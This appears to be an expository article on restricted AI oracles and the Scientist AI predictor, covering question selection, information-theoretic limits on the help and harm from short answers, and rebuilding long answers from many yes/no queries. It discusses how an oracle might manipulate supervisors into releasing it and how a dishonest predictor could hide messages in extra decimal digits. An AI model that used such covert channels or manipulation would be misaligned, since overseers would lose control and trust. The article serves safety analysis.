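# Question selection in restricted AI oracles

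## Restricted oracles and the choices left to the questioner

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions, so any effect it has on the world comes through whoever reads its answers. A restricted oracle may return only yes or no, a probability, or one item from a list that its operators drew up beforehand. This restriction applies to the answers, not the questions, so a person, a computer program or another AI system still has to decide what to ask, in what order, and when to stop.

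Suppose a research foundation has 32 applications and money for one. It also has an oracle that knows much more about the relevant sciences than its staff do, but its board allows the oracle to answer only yes or no. The programme officer cannot ask for a report on the applications, but she can ask one yes-or-no question after another, starting with whether application 12 will produce a result that another laboratory confirms within three years.

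### Why restrict the answers

An oracle seems to offer the knowledge of a very capable AI system without letting that system act. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, report the hope that this would avoid the immediate need to solve the value alignment problem of giving a powerful system goals compatible with human ones.

Even a written answer influences its reader. If the programme officer could ask for a ten-page memo, she would get ten pages of argument from a system that may know more about her field, and perhaps about her, than she does. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list ways such a system might gain more control: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers that shift events until somebody releases it. Sarma and Hay quote an earlier warning by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg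 and Nick Bostrom that an advanced oracle "could guess the weaknesses of each individual" and find the arguments that would persuade each one.

There is little evidence that an oracle could persuade its supervisors to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which a player acting as the oracle succeeded surprisingly often, but both players were human. They concede that the risk is hard to model, so they assume the worst. Their oracle maximises a reward and can produce any of the outputs o₁, …, oₙ, plus one further output, e, that eventually leads to its release and earns the highest reward available. Any intelligent oracle would produce e. They propose two remedies. The first, a "counterfactual oracle", removes the incentive by giving a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system scores it instead. The second prevents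 the oracle from producing e at all.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In the low-bandwidth design, the operators first write a list L of answers that they are satisfied could not lead to an escape, and the oracle must pick from L. At the extreme, L contains only yes and no. For richer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Picking one of 32 equally promising applications takes five bits.

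The reward matters as much as the list, and it must be episodic, meaning that it covers only a single answer and the events that show how good that answer was. An oracle whose reward also depended on later rounds could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The same problem can arise when several oracles each supply part of an answer.

Nobody strictly needs to put the question into words in this design. The list supplies one part of the question and the reward rule supplies the other. If L is a list of companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the coming week, they can pay the oracle

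R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where o is the company it picks, |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is that company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Reverse the ranking and the same list poses the opposite question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss a case very close to the foundation's. Someone has a list of research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed, but funding only the oracle's choice leaves nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a second project, drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This judgement can be entirely subjective. Somebody at the foundation therefore picks the candidates, the comparison and the standard of success before the oracle answers.

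Some questions are bad even with a safe list. Suppose the programme officer asks "Will application 12 succeed?" and funds it only on a yes. A yes brings funding that may well lead to success, and a no makes failure nearly certain, so either answer helps make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard such questions as the worst to put to a low-bandwidth oracle, which is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". They prefer questions whose outcome does not depend on anyone knowing the answer. Failing that, they accept "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The condition is that the same o′ in L maximises both E(R(o′) | o = ∅) and E(R(o′)), where ∅ is a blank answer and E is an expected value. No property of the list L guarantees this, so the person who frames the question has to ensure it.

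### The Scientist AI predictor

The other design is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two components. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the available observations, and an inference machine weighs those theories by their plausibility and answers queries. Each query pairs a question and its context with a candidate answer. The machine returns the probability of the candidate answer but does not compose one itself, so the questioner has to supply both the question and the candidate answer.

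Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. For the foundation, x might be "application 12 receives its full budget" and y "another laboratory confirms the main result within three years". The formal version stores this probability to a fixed precision, so the output usually carries more than one bit. A few lines of code can reduce it to a smaller set of answers. The paper defines a "confidence classifier" that returns True when the probability is close enough to 1, False when it is close enough to 0, and Unknown in between. This amounts to a list L of three items, and the foundation's board could apply such a rule to the predictor's output.

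Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the predictor is also stateless. Its output depends only on the current query, and it has no memory that it can write to and consult later. The same query therefore gets the same number whenever it is asked. If the officer's ninth question depends on the answer to her eighth, she has to carry that answer forward in her own memory, her notes or her software.

Bengio and colleagues call the other property consequence-invariant training. The training target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by conditioning a broad initial set of beliefs on a fixed dataset. The training error is zero for that posterior and positive for every other predictor. The procedure also must not contain any signal that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. For example, if application 12 wins a prize after a favourable forecast, engineers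 may record the prize as an observation in the dataset for a later training run, but they may not keep one version of the predictor over another because its forecasts brought about prizes. The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

The 2026 paper states this as a symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves the initial probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if the chance of moving from one version of the predictor to the next is unchanged when σ relabels both:

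ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where ν is the training process and t counts its steps. A procedure that favoured predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely futures would break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement and admit that a tester could hardly certify it from the predictor's behaviour alone.

### One correct probability per query

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues conclude from the form of the query that the Scientist AI has almost no freedom in what it outputs. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, minimises the affordances and aims to eliminate the goals. Each query has one correct probability according to the world model, and at the optimum of training the predictor can return only that probability. If the correct figure for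 application 12 is 0.31, the predictor returns 0.31, regardless of who is asking or what the foundation does next. There is no second, equally correct answer that it could choose because the effects would serve a hidden goal.

The claim is much stronger than anything the low-bandwidth design offers, since a low-bandwidth oracle can still choose freely from L. But the two papers attach conditions to the claim, and each condition leaves something for the questioner to decide.

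No real training run reaches the optimum. Bengio and colleagues formally assume that, as training goes on, the share of queries with an error above a shrinking margin falls to zero. They measure that share over the queries that the "run-time query-selection process" produces, and they note that rare queries may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training. A different questioner would ask a different mix of queries, so evidence of accuracy on a programme officer's ordinary questions would not automatically carry over to a search program that looks for unusual ones.

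A query with a contradictory premise has no single right answer. The probability of y given x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible ("application 12 receives its full budget and receives no money"), this is zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues consider this a vulnerability because it would let a hidden goal influence the answer. They want such queries to be rejected by a guardrail, a check that blocks an answer or action when the estimated risk is too high. The guardrail would also reject queries whose premise is very improbable.

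Then there are forecasts that affect what they forecast. Suppose the foundation publishes its figures. A forecast of 0.9 for application 12 attracts other donors and makes 0.9 about right, while a forecast of 0.1 frightens them off and makes 0.1 about right. The 2026 paper asks for a released value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where the do-term stands for the act of releasing q. In words, the forecast must still be the predictor's forecast once it takes account of its own publication. Several values of q may pass this test, or none. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to the scaffold, the ordinary program code that sends queries to the predictor and passes on the answers, and they require explicit criteria that people can audit. This seems a sensible place to put the choice. It is still a choice, though, and it now belongs to whoever writes the code.

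### What the questioner still decides

Even when uniqueness holds perfectly, it determines only the answer to "x, therefore how likely is y?" and leaves the questioner to choose x and y.

The questioner's first choice is wording. "Will application 12 succeed?" and "Will another laboratory confirm its main result?" concern different outcomes with different probabilities, and a perfect predictor would answer both correctly. With an imperfect system, the wording can also determine whether it gives a sound answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives a small example from another kind of oracle, a model that answers questions about a second model's internal state. The experimenters held that state fixed and changed only the question. "What answer is this model going to give?" scored 2 hits out of 16, "What is the model recommending?" scored 7, and "Is the model going to say walk or drive?",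 the only one that named the possible answers, scored 11. Sixteen trials per question are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap between 2 and 11 is hard to ignore.

The questioner chooses the context separately. If the foundation asks about application 12 on the condition that it gets the money, the answer can't fulfil itself by influencing the funding decision. Context can also make a query safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical world in which the system's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. This is close to the idea of a counterfactual oracle. They also advise not mentioning the AI system in the query, since a hidden agent might otherwise work out its own situation from the questions.

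The questioner or her board also decides which answers the oracle may give. An application left off the list cannot win. Under a yes/no rule with a threshold of 0.5, a project at 0.51 gets the same answer as one at 0.99, and moving the threshold changes which projects get a yes without changing the predictor.

Because the predictor is stateless, changing the order of a fixed list of queries does not change the answers. Order matters when the questioner uses one answer to choose the next query (adaptive questioning) or acts on the world between queries. For a low-bandwidth oracle, order also matters for safety. Armstrong and O'Rourke want each sub-question checked and its reward settled before the next one begins.

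Last, someone decides when to stop asking. An officer who stops at the first yes funds the first acceptable application she happened to ask about, while one who asks about all 32 can at least see how many pass. If she rephrases the question about a favourite application until she gets a yes, that yes tells her rather little. The decision to stop also affects the risk of harm, since Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. Passing the guardrail on each query does not establish that the whole sequence is safe, so whoever deploys the oracle has to check or assume that separately.

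### A person, a program or an AI system

These decisions make up a question policy, which is the rule, written or not, that the questioner uses to pick queries and decide when to stop. It matters who or what holds this policy.

At the foundation, the programme officer may write every question herself, perhaps a few dozen in an afternoon, limited by what she knows and thinks to ask. The foundation may instead run a fixed program that asks the same question about each of the 32 applications and ranks the probabilities. The program can't come up with new questions, but it is fast and anyone can read its code. A short program can also do more than rank. Bengio and colleagues note that code turns the predictor into an agent if it repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the answers. A third option is to use a second AI system, a proposer, which reads the applications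 and the earlier answers and suggests what to ask next, with or without the officer's approval. The proposer may find questions she would never have thought of. But it may also have been trained on the consequences that the predictor's training leaves out, in which case its questions can reintroduce the goals that the designers kept out of the predictor's answers.

The formal guarantees do not cover any of the three. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harm caused by the predictor's own misalignment, and they exclude human misuse, adversarial queries and the safety of agentic scaffolds. That leaves open how much the whole system's capability and risk would change if the questioner were different but the oracle and its permitted answers stayed the same.

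## How much a short answer can change what its reader does

The programme officer could plan her whole session with the oracle in advance. She would write down ten yes-or-no questions and what she will do for each possible sequence of answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so her plan contains at most 1,024 different actions. In general, k answers, each chosen from m options, allow at most mᵏ different actions.

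The m options include every answer she can tell apart from the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in their list, and yes, no and blank allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of answers over ten rounds. If the oracle can also choose how long to take to answer, and she notices the delay, that adds more options. She can fix a rule for choosing each question from the answers so far, instead of fixing the questions themselves, and ten yes/no answers still allow at most 1,024 sequences.

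### The limit on help

Suppose the foundation has a safe with a six-digit code. All million codes are equally likely, the lock allows one attempt, and the oracle knows the code. Without advice, the officer opens the safe with probability p = 1/1,000,000.

Now let her ask k yes/no questions. Write t for a run of answers and aₜ for the action that her plan assigns to it. Then

P(success) = Σₜ P(the answers are t and aₜ succeeds) ≤ Σₜ P(aₜ succeeds) ≤ 2ᵏp

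The equality splits her successes according to the answers she got. The first inequality drops the condition that she got t, which can only make each term larger. The last step holds because there are at most 2ᵏ of these actions, and none succeeds with probability above p, since she could have taken any of them without asking anything.

Ten answers therefore raise her chance to at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With twenty answers the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer rules out certain success. Twenty are enough here, because she can ask for the code's twenty binary digits one at a time. To reach a success probability q she needs at least log₂(q/p) answers, or 19 for an even chance.

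A thought experiment leads to the same bound. An officer without an oracle could toss k coins and treat the results as answers. The results have probability 2⁻ᵏ of matching the oracle's answers, and if they match, she does as well as if she had asked. Her chance of success without the oracle is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ times her chance with it. This argument also covers a questioner with limited time or computing power, as long as p measures what that same questioner could achieve alone.

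Computer scientists who study information leaks use more general versions of this calculation to measure how much an attacker, in the officer's place, learns about a secret from a system's outputs. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) reports the "miracle" theorem, which covers any payoff between 0 and 1 rather than just success or failure. Under this theorem, the outputs cannot multiply the attacker's expected payoff by more than the limit for guessing the secret itself. Mestel also shows that for a deterministic system, this limit is the number of different outputs the attacker can see under the best strategy, even over many rounds.

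An oracle that makes random errors helps less. The corresponding limit is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's highest probability under any state of the world. For a yes/no oracle that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 instead of 2. Ten such answers with independent errors multiply the officer's chance by at most 1.8¹⁰, or about 357.

The bound is informative only when unaided success is unlikely. If her favourite application has a 20% chance of succeeding, three answers raise the limit to 160%, which rules nothing out. The bound can also look large or small depending on the measure. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the ratio of success probabilities, with and without the output, with the ratio of failure probabilities. In the safe example, ten answers multiply the chance of success by 1,024 but reduce the chance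 of failure only from 99.9999% to 99.8976%.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the failure ratio reaches its minimum when the reader is deciding between two equally likely possibilities, the two that the outputs distinguish best. A reliable yes/no answer that separates those two removes all the remaining risk of error, so a single bit can settle a decision that somebody has already narrowed to two options.

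### The limit on harm

The same sum limits what a hostile oracle can do. Suppose it knows everything about the world and picks its answers to cause as much harm as possible. It can succeed only if at least one response in the officer's plan is harmful as things actually stand, so

P(harm) ≤ Σₜ P(aₜ causes harm)

If each of 1,024 responses has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the total chance of harm is at most about 0.1%. The oracle's intelligence does not affect this bound, because the most it can do is pick the worst response in the plan.

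The officer must fix her responses in advance because someone has to estimate those probabilities before hearing any answer. If she decides how to respond only after reading the answers, there are still at most 1,024 possible reactions, but nobody has examined them or can estimate any of the terms. A strange run of answers might lead her to dismiss a reviewer or skip a safety check, neither of which would have appeared in a plan.

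The sum also counts whole sequences of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they are tempted to ask two oracles for five bits each. Even if the operators have checked all 32 messages that either oracle can send, they would be acting on one of 1,024 combinations, and the bound requires an estimate for each.

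The officer can lower the limit by planning fewer distinct actions. If every one of her 1,024 runs ends in a grant to one of the 32 applicants, the sum has only 32 terms, because a grant that is harmful in one run is harmful in every run that leads to it. The most the oracle can help her also falls, from 1,024p to 32p.

Both limits assume that the questions themselves add no information. A proposer that already knew the code could reveal part of it through its choice of question, so the officer would have to count its suggestions as answers too.

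### Answers that the questioner can predict

When the questioner can partly predict a yes/no answer, it carries less than one bit on average. The measure is entropy:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that she gives to the i-th answer before asking. If the officer is 90% sure that application 12 will fail, a "no" carries about 0.15 bits and a "yes" about 3.3 bits, and the average is 0.47. If she is 99% sure, the average falls to 0.08, so ten independent questions of that kind supply less than one bit between them.

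An oracle can have a good record of correct answers and still give its reader no information. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to work out whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. If only one candidate record in ten was in the training data, an attacker who always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. An oracle that rejected every application would also be right 90% of the time at a foundation where nine projects in ten fail. High entropy doesn't guarantee useful information either, because an oracle that answers by tossing a coin produces one bit per answer but no information about the application.

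Because entropy is an average, it can also make a rare but decisive answer look unimportant. The question "Is the code 483,920?" has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, since the officer is almost certain the answer will be no. Asking it still doubles her chance of opening the safe, from one in a million to two in a million, because she can try that code after a yes and a different one after a no. Asking for a single binary digit of the code also doubles her chance.

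The better question helps her more than the other only if she can ask more than once. Ten guesses at particular codes raise her chance to 11 in a million, while learning ten binary digits raises it to 1,024 in a million. This is because the guesses have only eleven useful outcomes (a yes to one of the ten, or ten noes), while the digits have 1,024.

Mestel recounts an example by Geoffrey Smith in which a system reveals an entire secret, such as a cryptographic key, one time in eight and nothing otherwise. The system can sound fairly secure despite this risk, because seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains on average. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, a set of lecture slides by Bultan (2021), makes the same distinction between average behaviour and the worst case. Entropy is a good guide to which questions are worth asking an honest oracle, but counting the possible responses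 seems wiser when the oracle is hostile.

### Probabilities with many decimals

How much information a probability can carry depends on how finely it is rounded. A probability rounded to two decimals can take 101 values, or about 6.7 bits. With six decimals it can take 1,000,001 values, or about 20 bits, which is enough to open the safe after one query.

The officer only has to find the right question, such as "If someone draws one of the million codes at random, how likely is it to be lower than this safe's code?" If the code is 483,920, a predictor that has this information and reports the true probability returns 0.483920. If the foundation's software had rounded the answer to 0.48, about 10,000 codes would have remained possible.

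A dishonest system could hide a message in its answer to even an ordinary question. If 0.31 is a good enough estimate for application 12, then so is 0.310483 or 0.314920, and the outcome of one project would not show which was better. The system could therefore use the last four digits to encode about 13 bits of information about some other subject. The Scientist AI predictor would also have this freedom unless its training reached the optimum.

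Noise limits how much an investigator can learn from extra digits. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) study methods that explain a model's output by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. They treat each number returned as a noisy message about which features of the input matter, and show that these messages supply at most a fixed amount of information per query. Identifying 3 relevant features out of 32, for instance, requires about 12.3 bits, or at least seven queries at 2 bits per query. When the explanation requires more information per query than the outputs can supply, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, regardless of computing power.

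This result doesn't make long decimals safe. The noise in Karakaya and Ercetin's model comes from randomness in the system and from the simplified picture the investigator tries to fit to it. A dishonest oracle could choose the digits that would be noise in an honest oracle's answer. Rounding the number before anyone reads it removes those digits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not limit how much data their counterfactual oracle can output, so it can return real numbers and answer many questions at once. Its safety depends on how it is rewarded, not on the length of its answers.

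### What the questioner can do with an answer

The limit on help is a multiple of p, the questioner's chance of succeeding alone. If the officer already knows the first two digits of the code, p is one in 10,000 and 14 answers are enough instead of 20. Her plan can also include only actions she is able to carry out, so a yes to "Is it the appendix?" may lead a surgeon to operate, but not an accountant.

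Computing power can matter even more. The clearest example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop running. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose an oracle can, and someone wants to know which of 1,023 programs stop. Asking about each program separately takes 1,023 questions, but Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* explains how to find out with ten.

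The questioner first writes a new program that runs all 1,023 programs side by side and stops as soon as 512 of them have stopped. Asking the oracle whether this new program stops reveals whether at least 512 of the originals do. If the answer is yes, the questioner next asks about 768, and if it is no, about 256. The number of programs that stop is between 0 and 1,023, and each answer halves the range, so ten answers determine it exactly.

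Suppose 783 of the 1,023 programs eventually stop. With that number from the ten answers, the questioner can run all the programs until 783 have stopped, and then knows that the other 240 never will. The computer needs the answers only to determine when to stop waiting. It does everything else, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

Gasarch credits this result to Beigel, Hay and Owings, who found it independently in the early 1980s, and calls it the first theorem in the field of bounded queries. Beigel and Gasarch founded the field, which studies how many questions one must ask an oracle to solve a problem.

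The method relies heavily on correct answers. Gasarch considers seven programs, of which three stop. If false answers lead the questioner to expect four, she waits forever for a fourth to stop. If the count is too low, she finishes early and wrongly concludes that programs that were still going to stop never will.

Ten yes/no answers still leave at most 1,024 candidate results, as the counting argument requires, and here each candidate corresponds to one of the 1,024 possible counts. Gasarch's survey also contains a proof that no method can settle every set of 1,024 programs with ten yes/no questions, no matter which oracle answers them.

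The trick also doesn't work for every problem. It depends on anyone who runs a program that stops eventually seeing it stop. In a harder version of the problem, the programs can consult a halting oracle, so a questioner with an ordinary computer cannot check them this way. Another theorem in the survey implies that settling k of those cases takes k answers.

The foundation could use the same method for 31 pilot studies, if it can afford to start them all and if every success eventually becomes apparent. It would learn from five answers how many studies will succeed. Once that many have succeeded, it can cancel the rest.

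### Wentworth's conjecture

In 2023 John Wentworth asked readers of the online forum LessWrong how much control over the world a system can gain from a little information. He conjectured that observing n additional bits allows at most n additional "bits of optimization". To measure optimization, he imagined giving the system a random goal and asked how many bits about that goal an onlooker could recover from the outcome. In his simplest example, the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden bit and 1 if it doesn't. Seeing the hidden bit increases the system's control over the outcome from zero bits to exactly one.

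Suggestions from readers led Wentworth to a counterexample involving a lock, and he concluded that the conjecture was false. The action consists of a guess at a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and blank otherwise. A system without the password has about a billionth of a bit of control on average. With the password it has a million bits, so observing 50 bits increases its control by nearly a million bits. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the LessWrong user dr s (2023) answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many", since the message behind the lock can be any length.

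The lock is consistent with the bound on success. A random guess opens it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and fifty yes/no answers can multiply that probability by at most 2⁵⁰, which is just enough to make success certain. The bound limits how likely the questioner is to succeed, but not how much happens when she does.

A one-for-one exchange does hold for a narrower aim, making the outcome more predictable. If X is the initial state of the environment and A is the action, then

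ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; A)

where ΔH is the reduction in the environment's entropy, ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction that any action chosen without looking could achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X; A) is the number of bits that the action reflects about the state. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to the best blind result. Opening a safe is a different aim, because what matters there is which outcome occurs, however predictable it was.

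Some readers thought the lock was an unfair example, because most of the world doesn't respond to passwords. Another pointed to the Haber process, in which knowing the right catalyst lets people make large amounts of food and explosives. The reply was that the catalyst helps only someone who also knows what is in the tank and how pure it is. In the discussion of dr s's post, a reader described a button that opens many doors at once. There are still only two possible outcomes, depending on whether the button is pressed, and whoever connected the doors to it had already done most of the work of opening them.

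That last objection fits the foundation's position well. A yes from the oracle may release ten million dollars, but only because the board had already raised the money and decided that a yes would release it.

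## Rebuilding a long answer from many short ones

The foundation's board limits the length of each answer but not the number of answers. If the programme officer wants a ten-page memo, she can ask the oracle for it in short pieces and assemble them herself. How she divides the memo determines how many questions she needs and whether the pieces fit together.

### Asking for a position in a list

In the simplest method, the one used to open the safe, the officer numbers the N possible answers from 0 to N − 1 and asks for each binary digit of the correct answer's number. This takes log₂N questions, rounded up. Nobody has to write out the list, as long as some rule gives every possible answer a number.

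The officer doesn't need to understand the subject either, and only has to know what form the answer will take. For example, the first five decimal places of √17 can take only 100,000 values, so seventeen yes/no questions, each asking whether one binary digit of the five-digit number is 1, are enough to get the correct digits, 12310. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) discuss the same example in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study of small language models that put yes/no questions to a larger one. They think no series of such questions will help, because a small model can't derive the digits. That seems right for questions about the small model's own working, which is mostly what the models in the study ask.

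She can ask for the digits in any order, or all at once, because no question depends on an earlier answer. The method works only if there is exactly one right answer. Suppose a list of 16 possible explanations for a failed pilot study contains two correct ones, numbers 3 and 12, or 0011 and 1100 in binary. For each digit, the officer asks whether a correct explanation has a 1 there. The honest answer is yes all four times, because number 12 has a 1 in each of the first two digits and number 3 has a 1 in each of the last two. She ends up with 1111, which is explanation 15 and is wrong.

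Asking about the lowest-numbered correct explanation would solve this, since there is only one. However, the oracle would then have to identify which correct explanation comes first, which can be harder than determining that a correct one exists.

### Extending a prefix

Prefix search solves the same problem with easier questions. Each query includes the part of the answer found so far (the prefix) and asks whether any acceptable answer begins with that prefix plus one more symbol.

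The standard example is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes the whole of it true. Take

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, only two assignments to a, b and c satisfy this formula, 010 and 101. Each variable is 1 in one of them, so asking separately whether each variable can be 1 would produce 111, which violates the last bracket. In a prefix search, the officer asks whether any solution begins with 1 (yes), whether any begins with 11 (no, so she continues from 10), and whether any begins with 101 (yes). She has a complete solution after three questions.

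A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one. Prefix search needs one answer to show that a solution exists and 300 more to write one out. It never reaches a dead end, because if some solution begins with the current prefix and no such solution sets the next variable to 1, then at least one sets it to 0. Each query, like the original question, is about whether a formula is satisfiable. For example, setting the first variable to 1 and simplifying leaves a formula with 299 variables for the oracle to check.

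Computer scientists call this reducing search to decision, or finding a solution using only answers about whether one exists. For a problem like this, an officer whose oracle can only answer yes or no must ask 301 questions, but can still get the full solution. The restriction also offers little protection, because the counting argument sets no useful limit on what 301 answers can convey.

She can at least check the result by putting the 300 values into the formula, so a dishonest oracle cannot get her to accept an invalid solution. It can still choose which valid solution she gets. If the formula has a million solutions, the oracle can lead her to any of them by answering no whenever a yes would take her away from that solution, and the final check would not reveal this. An honest oracle has no such choice, because every prefix question has one correct answer, so her order of asking determines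 which solution she reaches.

The officer could try the same method on prose, with questions such as "Does any acceptable memo begin with 'The trial failed because'?" If she tries the letters in alphabetical order, she gets the alphabetically first memo that meets her definition of acceptable, which may not be typical or good. Any gap in her definition could allow a strange text that technically qualifies, and the search would return that text if it came first.

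### When an existence answer is not enough

Search does not reduce to decision as neatly for every problem. It does reduce to decision for all NP-complete problems, including satisfiability. These are the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1991) construct, under an unproven assumption, another problem in NP for which search does not reduce to decision. If the assumption holds, no program can find this problem's solutions in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the length of the input, even with an oracle that says whether any given case has a solution.

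Bellare and Goldwasser assume that deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time differ. This means that, in time growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for inputs of length n, a machine that could guess solutions and only had to check them would solve more problems than an ordinary machine. The assumption implies the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP, but they leave open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough for their result.

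Bellare and Goldwasser construct an artificial problem, but they also suggest a natural candidate, which is deciding whether a number is a square modulo N. For example, 37 is a square modulo 77, because 24² = 576 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 77. An oracle could confirm that 37 is a square without giving any hint that 24 is a square root. For large N, finding such roots is about as hard as factoring N, and they know of no way to factor N using only answers about which numbers are squares.

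The officer could get round this by changing the question. "Does 37 have a square root modulo 77 whose first binary digit is 1?" is also a yes/no question, and if the oracle can answer questions like it, she can find the root by prefix search. Pitassi and co-authors (1995) note that every search problem reduces to a related decision problem. This is consistent with Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem, because there the oracle may answer only the original question about existence. They also report a result by Selman that, if P ≠ NP, then for some problems answers about existence give no fast way to answer questions about prefixes.

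The difficulty therefore depends on what the oracle can answer, not on how long its answers are. The officer might be able to rebuild the long answer with a general-purpose oracle, but not with a special-purpose program that can only recognise squares.

### Writing text one token at a time

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text y₁, …, y_T in context x is a product with one factor for each token:

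P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses the same rule in logarithms, where the product becomes a sum. The Scientist AI predictor does not compose text, but a scaffold can use the rule to generate text from its predictions. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

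With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, asking about every token separately would take 50 million queries for a text of 500 tokens. Repeatedly halving the vocabulary takes far fewer queries. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that the next token is in the first half, picks that half with that probability and the other half otherwise, and then divides the chosen half again. After at most 17 rounds, one token is left, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The chance of ending up with a particular token is the product of the probabilities of the choices leading to it, which equals the predictor's probability for that token. The 500 tokens therefore take at most 8,500 queries.

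An oracle that can only answer yes or no also needs about 17 answers per token, but the officer has to ask about one specific text, such as the memo the oracle would have written if the board had allowed it. If each answer could refer to a different memo, the result would be a mixture of them, like explanation 15. She can prevent this by including all the tokens recovered so far in every query.

Rinberg and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 16.61 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,277, or 8,305 bits for 500 tokens. This figure assumes that every token is equally likely, which is far from true. After "The trial failed because the", almost anyone could rule out most of the vocabulary.

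The officer can use this if she has her own modest language model. She places every possible text in dictionary order along a line from 0 to 1, giving each text a length equal to its probability under her model. She then finds the text at the midpoint and asks whether the memo comes before it in that order. The answer rules out half of the line, and she repeats the process on the other half. A memo with probability 2⁻ᵏ under her model takes about k questions. This is arithmetic coding, a standard data compression method, carried out through questions.

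Rinberg and colleagues measured how far a shared model compresses text from conversations between people and chatbots. An open model, Mistral-7B, reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size on average. Versions adapted to the topic reduced it to 0.09, while gzip, an ordinary compression program, reduced it only to 0.77. In a separate test on competition mathematics, they asked a large model to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible, then compressed the result to 0.039 of the original size. If these ratios held for the officer's memo, she would need roughly this many answers.

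| Method | Share of original size | Yes/no answers for 500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every token equally likely | 1 | 8,300 |
| gzip | 0.77 | 6,400 |
| Shared language model | 0.18 | 1,500 |
| Shared model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 750 |
| Brief rewrite, then shared model | 0.039 | 320 |

The figures are approximate, partly because Rinberg and colleagues measured the ratios against the compressing model's own vocabulary. The ratios also vary by subject. The unadapted model compressed role-play and fiction to 0.11 but code and technical text only to 0.28.

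In ordinary compression, sender and receiver both run the model and must compute exactly the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can compound and make the rest of the text unreadable. The officer's version avoids this because her model only decides which text to ask about, and her question gives that text in full. This makes her questions very long, but the board has not limited their length.

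The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal, which rejects queries with very improbable premises, could interfere with building a long answer this way. If text compresses to 0.18 of its original size, a token carries about three bits, so a particular ten-token opening has a probability of around 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. If the guardrail treated all the text written so far as a premise, it would reject nearly every query after the first few words. The operators would have to exempt that text or do without this method.

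### The cost of errors

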